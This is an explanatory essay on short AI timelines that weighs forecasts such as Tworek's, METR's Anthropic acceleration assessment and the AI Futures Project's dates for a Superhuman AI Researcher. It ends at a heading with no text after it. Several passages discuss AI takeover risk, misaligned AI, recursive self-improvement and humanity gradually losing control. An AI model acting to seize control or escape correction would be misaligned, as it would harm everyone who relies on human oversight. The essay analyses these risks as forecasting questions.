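# Short AI timelines and the race mindset: the belief that only two years remain

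## What does it mean to say there are two years left?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated milestone. Some forecasters ask when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers. Others ask about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, or about transformative AI, which would change civilisation at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A "short" timeline now means one that puts the milestone within about five years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, "short" meant something like ten to twenty years, which is about what many sceptics say today.

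By late 2026 several prominent people in AI were giving timelines of two years or less. A blunter version is that about two years remain before nothing anyone does will matter. That wording has no documented author, but people have made similar-sounding claims about quite different events. Jerry Tworek's is one example.

### Tworek's forecast

Tworek, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, spent seven years there and helped to build its reasoning models o1 and o3. In August 2026 an interviewer on the show MTS asked him how much longer humans would have to stay in the research loop. *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives his answer in a Chinese translation by 许. His rough estimate there is that human researchers will keep playing an important part in AI discovery for at least two more years. The article's opening summary,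 however, says that only two years remain. Later in the article, he predicts that in two years the whole cycle, from having an idea to checking it against data, will run automatically, and that people will be no more decisive in it than they are in chess now.

"At least two years" gives a minimum and "only two years" gives a maximum, so they are different forecasts. Tworek probably has a tentative estimate of roughly two years in mind, but the headline gives the number without saying that it is tentative.

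His account of present systems is more cautious than the headline too. He thinks agents, meaning AI programs that carry out long tasks alone, are very good at following clear instructions but poor at open-ended exploration. He says most of their ideas are bad, and no model yet understands the field as a person does after ten years in it. He does see a gain in execution, where an experiment that takes a day instead of a month goes thirty times faster. For his forecast to come true, agents would have to acquire in about two years the judgement he says they lack, and faster experiments do not by themselves show that they will.

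Tworek also has a stake in the answer. The Decoder reports that he left OpenAI in January 2026 and then founded Core Automation, which aims to build "the most automated AI lab in the world". That is a reason to discount his confidence somewhat, but not to ignore him, because he has seen the work from inside. Around the time he left, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) could arrive by 2029. AGI is a separate milestone from automated AI research, so his dates for the two can differ.

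### Four meanings of "nothing matters"

In the interview Tworek repeats a line that he says researchers now tell one another all the time: their jobs have only days left, so they should do what they can now and rest afterwards. This may be the closest documented statement to "two years before nothing matters", but it is about researchers' own work losing its value. Tworek sounds cheerful about the prospect. A good deal would still matter to the people he imagines, who live like ancient Greek philosophers, meeting in the square to talk and exercise, and pursue excellence as athletes do, without an economic reason.

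A more worrying meaning is that people have only two years left to influence events. The end of this period is usually called the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity passes this point during 2027. Researchers might still have jobs and shops might still be open, even though people had lost control over the outcome. People who work on AI safety or AI policy are trying to preserve that control, so they feel a pressure from the deadline that a researcher who merely expects to be out of work does not.

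The phrase can also be about money. Most people who become wealthier do so by selling their labour. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, they can no longer do this, and whoever owns the shares, land and computer chips at that point stays ahead. On this reading, each person has two years to secure a place in a distribution of wealth that will then stay fixed. Besides capable AI, this argument requires wages to collapse permanently and governments to leave ownership alone afterwards. A state that can still tax can redistribute wealth even if nobody has a job.

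Finally, the speaker may mean that humanity will not survive. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment (AI acting on aims its developers did not intend) stops people from going about life normally. Shlegeris counts death and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as a major war or the release of bioweapons, so his figure is not a 20% chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10%, but over a decade rather than a year. Wennerberg complains that Hubinger delivered his number like a fun fact and that Shlegeris buried his under dry qualifiers. The complaint about tone may be fair, but readers need the qualifiers to know which event Shlegeris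 gave a probability for.

Extinction would settle the other three questions, but answering those questions would not settle whether humanity goes extinct. AI could replace every AI researcher while governments remain firmly in control, and humanity could lose control of its future and still live in comfort. Evidence that research jobs are about to disappear is therefore not by itself evidence that humanity is about to go extinct, and anyone who draws that conclusion needs a further argument.

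### Two years until what?

That argument is usually recursive self-improvement: AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls the stage at which AI could take over the work the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR. A company has reached it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz reasons that a company with an SAR can use it to build better AI, and so quickly arrives at a system that could automate all white-collar work, or at superintelligence outright. If he is right about the speed, these much larger events would come within months of Tworek's date for the end of human AI research. If the loop runs slowly, they could come many years later.

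Recursive self-improvement may not start on a particular day. Mowshowitz considers it to have begun in earnest once humans are less and less involved, progress is producing further progress, and this can be expected to continue through advances that would previously have taken many years. A company that uses AI to write much of its code has not necessarily reached that stage.

People use the word "timeline" for many things, so Mowshowitz lists six dates that a speaker might mean: when an AI system has particular capabilities, when AI has some impact in the physical world, when the point of no return arrives, when AI has taken over AI research with humans functionally out of the loop, when AIs are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish the date of a capability, the date of its effects and the date after which nobody can change course.

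OpenAI's schedule is an example of a capability date. Chiang's *OpenAI 首席科學家重新定義「持續學習」*, drawing on an interview with the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that OpenAI aims to have a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI could miss these targets. Even if it meets the second one on time, a hospital or a shipping firm could not tell from that date when its own work will change.

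A single person's forecast can have a wide gap between AI's capabilities and its effects. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, in November 2026. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. His median for full automation is 2040. Quoting only one of these figures could make him look like an alarmist or a sceptic.

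The point of no return is the hardest of these dates to forecast, because people might pass it without noticing. Mowshowitz expects people to lose control gradually, with no single decisive moment. The point of no return might come before most of the visible effects, if people hand over decisions one at a time while the economy looks ordinary. It might also come long after the capability, or never, if people can still correct or switch off the systems they build.

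Ord sets his threshold at the point when AI becomes capable enough to bring about dramatic, civilisation-wide changes. He offers three rough markers for this: AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this point because people mostly want their plans to produce results before it, and events are likely to disrupt plans that mature later. The markers mix a capability (AI *could* take over) with effects (people *have* lost their livelihoods), which makes the threshold somewhat untidy, and Ord acknowledges that it is vague. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly plan for from below, though once they are inside it they may not agree on when they entered. Reaching the threshold would not mean that nothing matters, since a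 disrupted plan may still have been worth making.

### A possibility and a median

Two people who agree on the event can still mean different things by "two years", because a timeline is a spread of probabilities over dates and a single number is only one point on it. Often that point is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Sometimes it is the mode, the most likely year, or just a date by which the event has a large enough chance to be alarming.

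Compare a forecaster who sees a 25% chance within two years with another whose median is two years. To fill in the later years one needs an assumption, and the simplest is that every two-year period carries the same chance *p*, provided the event has not happened yet. The probability that it has happened by year *t* is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/2). With *p* at 0.25 and at 0.5, this gives:

| | 25% chance within two years | Median of two years |
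|---|---|---|
| Chance within 2 years | 25% | 50% |
| Chance within 5 years | 51% | 82% |
| Chance within 10 years | 76% | 97% |
| Time until the chance reaches 50% | 4.8 years | 2 years |
| Time until the chance reaches 90% | 16 years | 6.6 years |

Both forecasters could sincerely say "we may have only two years", but the one with the 25% figure thinks there is a 75% chance that the two years will pass without the event. If they do, that is only mild evidence against either forecast, since even the forecaster with the two-year median gave that outcome even odds.

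The constant chance is a crude assumption, because real forecasts tend to rise to a peak and then trail off for decades. Ord's example is Kokotajlo's forecast, from early 2026, of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo put only 27% on it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A newspaper could have correctly reported that a leading forecaster's most likely year was 2028, even though he thought it would probably not happen by then. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing all this and concluding that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen, which he thinks is a better summary than "four years".

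Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate. Patel reports that in the November debate, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it at 20%. Since 2029 was about two years and a month away, Kokotajlo's median was roughly two years or less, while Erdil considered an explosion that soon possible but unlikely. The two men agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a plan at either figure. That seems right for deciding whether to prepare at all, but less right for someone deciding whether to abandon a five-year project, since that decision depends mostly on whether the chance is 20% or above 50%.

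Forethought's essay argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should keep everyone's forecast wide, because anyone who gives a narrow one is assuming that equally informed people are mistaken. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. The essay's argument is strong against picking a favourite expert, but it is weaker when important evidence is new, because some of the disagreement may then come from people who have not caught up with it. Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, after an assessment by the evaluation group METR. Mowshowitz thinks they should have done so months earlier, but he also worries that some have overshot and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario when it is only a possibility. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

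### From a deadline to a race

Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, assuming people do nothing to slow down. The AI Futures Project's forecast of an SAR in 2027 likewise assumes that development continues on its current path. Companies and governments could push these dates back by pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI is developed without stopping it, or by pausing altogether.

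People who believe only two years remain could also respond by hurrying. The race mindset is the belief that arriving first matters so much that speed should outweigh caution. If a company's leaders expect AI research to be automated within two years, and think the first company to do it will soon be too far ahead to catch, they will see each month of safety testing as a month given to a rival. Rivals who share these beliefs will reason the same way when they see the company speed up, so a forecast that automation will come early can help make it come sooner.

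Someone can believe in a short timeline without accepting this conclusion. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives one of the shortest, saying AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

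## Why do some forecasters expect decisive change within two years?

Many of the shortest forecasts of November 2026 rely on a single investigation of Anthropic. The evaluation group METR sent staff into the company to find out how much AI was speeding up its research, and published the findings on 5 November. Within days, several well-known forecasters were citing them to argue that AI could take over AI research during 2027.

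### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it in detail. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute, the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

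METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a clear test of success. METR said its uncertainty was high and that it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. News reports tended to leave out that the estimate applied only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

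The main evidence that METR was able to publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only one way of analysing the scores. When METR analysed them in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be barely any change, to 2.9.

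When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4. METR suggests that the figure for Anthropic's models alone may be higher because Anthropic's earlier results were too low, which would exaggerate the change since then, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would make the Anthropic figure less reliable, while the second would make it more reliable. The published evidence does not show which is right.

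METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It thinks other factors probably helped start the speed-up in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". So if the doubling is real, it happened with people still directing the work.

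Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Readers can debate the 1.9 figure because METR published a graph of the scores, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

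Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. According to Brinsa, the company said in a report published in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private figures.

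The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it might imminently meet this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A company about to sell shares has reasons to look both fast and safe, so it is hard to say which way its estimates would be biased.

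### From a doubling to a date

The AI Futures Project responded five days later with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which first separated the acceleration due to AI from the rest and estimated that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Two simple calculations give similar figures. Taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra speed in the AECI estimate gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72.

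The estimated AI-driven speed-up depends heavily on the acceleration assumed. If the true acceleration is 1.3, at the low end of METR's range, the multiplicative calculation gives a speed-up of only 1.23. The 1.4 figure for all developers gives 1.31, and an acceleration of 3 gives 2.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The low-end result of 1.23 falls within that range, so it would have given him little reason for surprise.

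Lifland and colleagues compared the central figure with their earlier expectations. It put the real world five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. It was also far outside the predictions of their forecasting model, which simulates many possible futures under different assumptions. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November.

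They then threw out the simulated futures that did not match the new figure. In the rest, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growing from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most futures that only have to match the November figure.

Filtering like this is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is roughly right. But an observation to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence that something in the model is wrong. The group looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion. It also used several simpler methods, most of which extend a recent trend until it reaches the level expected of an SAR.

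| Method | Date for an SAR | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty | The recent pace continues, with no further acceleration from automation |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Growth is exponential and staff judge their speed-up accurately |
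| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 | The trend continues without extra speed from automation |
| Extend the rising benefit to software research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 | December relies on staff's estimates; July assumes there was no meaningful automation a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain the feedback loop |
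| Filtered simulations | February 2027 | The AI Futures model is still sound after the surprise |

The date given by the method based on staff's estimates depends partly on how uplift is measured. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so it makes sense to track uplift minus 1. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) did this in August for software engineers. On its scale, going from 3 times as fast to 5 times as fast is one doubling, because uplift minus 1 grows from 2 to 4.

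*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the same data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the share can't grow 26-fold again, because it can't exceed 100%. The projected date depends on how the forecaster assumes growth will slow as the share nears that limit, when the remaining tasks are probably the hardest.

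Five of the six methods put an SAR in 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all of them rely on Anthropic's recent pace, its automation data or its staff's impressions. If the company had an unusual year, most of the methods will be wrong together. However, several of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their estimates are conservative if that speed-up is real.

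All the group's forecasters now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, arrives before 2028. METR researcher Nikola Jurkovic is only a little more cautious, and in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence without a slowdown.

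### Compounding and diminishing returns

These dates depend on how much, if at all, progress in AI speeds up further progress. Suppose, for example, that a company would need four years (an invented figure) to reach an SAR at its present pace, and that each year's worth of progress at that pace makes AI good enough to double the speed of research.

If every block needs the same amount of research and the company's research speed doubles after each one, the first block takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and the fourth six weeks. The company reaches an SAR in just under two years.

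But ideas usually get harder to find. If each block needs *k* times as much research as the one before, and research gets twice as fast each time, then each block takes *k*/2 times as long as the one before. The four blocks together take 1 + *k*/2 + (*k*/2)² + (*k*/2)³ years.

| Research needed for each new block | Time for each of the four blocks, in years | Total | SAR date, starting at the end of 2026 |
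|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before (*k* = 1) | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 1.9 years | Late 2028 |
| 1.5 times as much | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 | 2.7 years | Autumn 2029 |
| Twice as much | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 years | End of 2030 |
| Three times as much | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 | 8.1 years | Early 2035 |

All four companies make the same progress throughout the first year, so measurements in December 2027 would not distinguish them, even though their dates for an SAR are up to six years apart. One year of faster progress is therefore weak evidence of whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz warns more generally in *Quickly, There's No Time* that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically.

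At *k* = 2, rising difficulty exactly cancels the help from better AI. If *k* is lower, each block takes less time than the last, and progress speeds up until it hits a limit the example leaves out, such as a shortage of chips. If *k* is higher, progress slows even though the AI keeps improving. People who expect an intelligence explosion believe that *k* is below 2 in the real world and will stay there for a long time.

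### Cotra's extrapolation and Christiano's forecast

Ajeya Cotra calls the Anthropic assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Her main reason is that doubling the overall pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

AI capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For total progress to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple their old rate. If compute used to contribute only half as much as algorithms, algorithms must contribute 2.5 times their old rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

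Better algorithms require both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter about equally, so if computing power stays fixed, output grows with the square root of labour. Doubling output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. A faster company also uses up its easy ideas sooner, so after several months it needs even more help to maintain its new pace. Cotra arrives at roughly a tenfold speed-up for researchers, and stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

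Redwood Research calls this kind of speed-up serial labour acceleration. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold acceleration is as useful as letting every employee work four hours without AI for each hour that passes, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. A tenfold acceleration is therefore different from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way. Cotra's tenfold figure would give each researcher ten days for every day that passes. She notes that it fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold uplift.

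Cotra then reasons that if researchers can already do in about a month what used to take a year, and better models shorten that further, the gains compound and superintelligence arrives within a year. She calls this the naive extrapolation. It requires the acceleration to compound, so *k* in the example above has to stay well below 2. Her own argument that easy ideas run out is a reason to think *k* might not stay that low.

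Paul Christiano gives a similar date for a different event. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking as a private citizen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an actual takeover next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that he also sees a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if companies move as fast as they can.

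These numbers are compatible because an AI system could be able to overthrow a government but never try, which makes a takeover less likely than the capability. The 50% figure has no one-year limit and assumes that companies go as fast as possible, so quoting it as Christiano's forecast for 2027 would be a serious mistake.

### Why Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo know the same published evidence, but Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In Patel's November debate, Erdil attributed most of this difference to one idea, the software-only singularity.

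Some forecasters think AI can drive an explosion in AI progress with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AIs would find more efficient ways to use the same resources, producing still better AIs, and this loop would improve efficiency by many orders of magnitude before it ran out. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, and gives it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. If he is right, progress has to wait for new chips, data and experiments even after AI does much of the research. That would help explain why his median date for full automation is 2040 even though he takes a fast explosion seriously.

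Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, though it could be 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then more likely than not accelerate a lot. As research speeds up, he expects the weaknesses of present systems, such as needing far more data than a person does to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly.

Every part of the forecast has to come true, so moderate disagreements about each part can produce a large disagreement about the whole. With invented numbers, someone who gives 85% to automation before 2029, 75% to a large acceleration afterwards and 85% to the remaining weaknesses disappearing in time gets 54%. Someone who gives 60%, 50% and 65% gets just under 20%. They differ by 20 to 25 percentage points at each step, which is enough to put their final forecasts on opposite sides of 50% even if neither person is ignoring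 evidence.

METR's assessment bears mostly on the first of these probabilities. It shows that AI may already be helping a lot with research, which makes early automation more likely. It provides much less evidence about how long the loop would last with a fixed stock of chips, which is the subject of Erdil's doubts. So it is reasonable that Kokotajlo's group changed its forecast a lot in November and Erdil did not follow.

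Erdil does expect fast progress in the meantime. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, and control robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed. If AI can do all this by then but still needs people to direct its research, Erdil's forecast will have been more accurate.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

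A sharp rise in one company's scores can have causes other than AI doing research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests one in a comment on the METR findings, part of the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later.

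This would also help explain why the acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. Part of their speed-up would fall in the earlier period, making the later period look less unusual. And if each company gets only one such doubling, the right forecast is a steeper straight line with no further acceleration. METR accepts that other factors probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI is now the main reason the fast pace continues. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this view, so the objection is hard to answer in public.

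Alternatively, a single model may account for much of the rise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appears to belong to a new tier of models larger than the company's Opus models. If the extra size caused the jump, later models could return to a slower pace. The scores of unreleased models in METR's data continue the faster trend, which is evidence against a jump alone. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, which is less than a doubling.

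The reports of a twelvefold uplift are much weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that they come from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji, and that METR itself treats them as very loose evidence. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because such questions are hard to answer accurately. Output is not a reliable guide either, since Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day almost certainly overstates the real gain.

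Tadepalli tests the large figures by asking what they imply. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up frontier AI. The 98% follows if a team's output grows only with the square root of its size. A sevenfold speedup would then be worth as much as 49 times the staff, so one in 49 of the researchers, working with AI, could match the output of the full team without it. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to this.

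OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 times for researchers and only 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress. These figures probably understate the effect of AI, since the alternative was an older model rather than no AI, and OpenAI's staff may get less help from AI than Anthropic's. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is only slightly higher. Still, asking researchers what they would give up seems more informative than asking them to estimate the speedup directly.

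His strongest objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, but not in the computing power used for experiments, which Cotra's calculation assumes stayed on trend. On Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth of experimental compute relative to trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably did increase that growth, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

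AI may still deserve some credit in that case, since its help made the extra experiments worth running. But the difference matters for the forecasts. A company can copy better software onto all its machines at once, but it has to buy or rent extra chips, or take them away from training and customers. An acceleration that relies on extra chips will therefore not compound as freely as one that relies on better AI researchers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because Anthropic redacted the details, outsiders can't tell how well METR could examine the need for extra chips.

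### Does faster AI research lead to superintelligence?

Even if METR is right about the cause, its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, argues that AI research consists mostly of such tasks. He compares it with mathematics, where AI recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours even though, by his account, it could not ask deep questions or open new fields. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they may find such a system limited. An AI company mainly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and it can test a method by running it. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

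That is a good argument for expecting an SAR early, but it gives less support to the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They think AI will need data from other fields, which takes time to collect however good the researchers are. A system cannot learn to run a hospital by improving its scores on programming tasks. METR's assessment contains no evidence about this step either way, so someone who doubted it before November has no reason to stop doubting it now.

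In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that a system like GPT-6 could not yet automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that people have. His case relies on automated researchers fixing this. Christiano goes further, arguing that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. If he is right, a lack of experience in hospitals would delay some useful applications without making the system any safer.

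The limits of the benchmarks could hide progress as well as exaggerate it. Anthropic's are increasingly saturated, meaning models already score close to full marks and have little room to show improvement. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

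Evidence from other companies gives some indication of whether Anthropic is typical. Patel reports that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This shows rapid adoption, but it doesn't measure what the researchers discovered. Google DeepMind's progress is harder to reconcile with the short forecasts. Tadepalli had dismissed it as a contender, reasoning that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but its new Gemini models then caught up on public benchmarks. DeepMind's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, but if a company with less help from AI can close the public gap in six months, that help probably doesn't yet decide which company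 leads.

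## How reliable have short AI deadlines been?

The investor Sarah Guo objects that people have predicted superintelligence "in 18 months" every 18 months for five years. If the predicted date keeps moving back, there is little reason to trust the latest one.

Some well-known people have repeatedly predicted short deadlines. A commenter on Benjamin Todd's earlier essay *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that something much like AGI was two to three years away, and gave the same estimate twenty months later. The commenter also notes that Elon Musk promised fully self-driving Teslas within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025. Musk's deadlines passed one after another, but Amodei's second has not yet run out.

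But Guo's objection is about forecasters as a group. In a field with thousands of researchers, somebody will always expect superintelligence in 18 months, and it may be a different person each time. One forecaster's mistake about 2023 is little reason to doubt another who expected 2028 all along, so a fair test has to follow the same people over time.

### Three misses in a row

Suppose a forecaster spends five years giving superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in each 18-month period. Five years contain three full periods. If the forecasts are right and the periods are independent, the chance that superintelligence arrives in none of them is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster was either unlucky or wrong about the odds.

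How much the misses count depends on the alternative forecast. For a sceptic who gives 10% per period, the probability of three misses is 0.9³, or 73%, which is 5.8 times the 12.5% implied by a 50% forecast. Someone who initially trusted both forecasts equally should now be about 85% confident in the sceptic's, and their own estimate for the next 18 months should fall from 30%, the average of the two, to 16%. That would still be a very high chance of something so important.

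Missed deadlines count heavily against people who said superintelligence *would* arrive in 18 months, but only mildly against those who said it *might*. Someone who gave each of three predictions a 25% chance of coming true would expect to miss all three with a probability of 42%, compared with one in a thousand for someone who gave each 90%.

The three misses may not be independent, because a single unknown obstacle could cause all of them. In the extreme case, where one coin toss settles all three periods, the chance of three misses is 50%. But a forecaster who believed this should have become much less confident after the first miss, so it does not excuse anyone who kept saying 50% each time.

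### A test in 2028

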